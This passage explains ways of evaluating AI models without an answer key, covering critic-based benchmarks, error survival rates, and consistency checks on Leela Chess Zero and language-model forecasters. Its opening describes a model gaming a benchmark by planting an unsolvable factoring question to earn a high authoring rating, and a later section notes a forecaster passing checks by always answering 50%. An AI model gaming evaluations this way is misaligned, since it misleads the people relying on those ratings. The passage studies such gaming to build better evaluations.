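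These rules don't stop an author from using planted solutions. A model with a computer could multiply two 300-digit primes and write a question that requires factoring the product, which no opponent is likely to do. The author would earn a high writing rating, but the question wouldn't show which solvers are better, because they would all fail.

Organisers could require at least one other model to solve each question. This would remove the factoring problem, but also any good question just beyond the current models. Organisers could instead keep such questions for later models and give the author no credit until a model solves them.

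An answer may also survive only because nobody found its mistake. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, question authors accepted 1,201 answers without objection, accounting for 63% of all outcomes. How far to trust such answers depends on how often the models are wrong and how often critics notice. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong and critics catch 90% of the errors, 82 answers survive and about 2% of them are wrong. On harder questions, 60 of 100 answers might be wrong and critics might catch only half of the errors. Then 70 answers would survive, and 43% of them would be wrong.

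Marro and colleagues acknowledge that future critics may refute an answer that current critics cannot. They consider this an advantage, since organisers can bring in stronger critics without writing new questions. Old ratings would then change, so anyone quoting one would need to give its date and the critics used.

### Finding errors without an answer key

People can also catch mistakes by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who says Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. The forecaster must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Otherwise, one of the two forecasts is wrong, though nobody can yet tell which.

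People can test systems far stronger than themselves by checking whether the systems' answers are consistent. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, a beginner can see that rotating the board 90 degrees doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues gave 200,000 such positions to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays much better than any person. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

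In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move and gave its side a 68% chance of winning. After that move, its estimate fell to zero. Letting Leela search eight times as many moves reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

Language models failed simpler checks. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5 refused bail to a defendant but granted it when the researchers made the criminal record worse. GPT-4's forecasts often broke the rules of probability.

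Consistency might also show which forecasters are best, even before the events happen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasters' consistency with their later Brier scores. One check used conditional probabilities. A forecaster who gives event A a 40% chance, and event B a 50% chance if A happens, should give both together a 20% chance. The correlation between violations of this rule and worse Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions the researchers generated from news articles.

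Other checks were much less useful. One tested whether the probabilities a model gave for an event happening and not happening added up to 100%. Its correlation with Brier scores was 0.60 on the first set of questions and −0.36 on the second. Such correlations may also arise partly because better models tend to do better at both the checks and forecasting.

A forecaster can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency checks. The adjusted forecasts did better on those checks, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the checks perfectly, though its answers give no information about which events will happen.

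Some apparent inconsistencies are also false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examined 967 cases by hand and found that 62% were real faults. Some of the others came from questions with more than one right answer. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity".

Ranking models by consistency could even put them in the wrong order. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, in a medical setting, more consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. A model with a firm false belief will give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.
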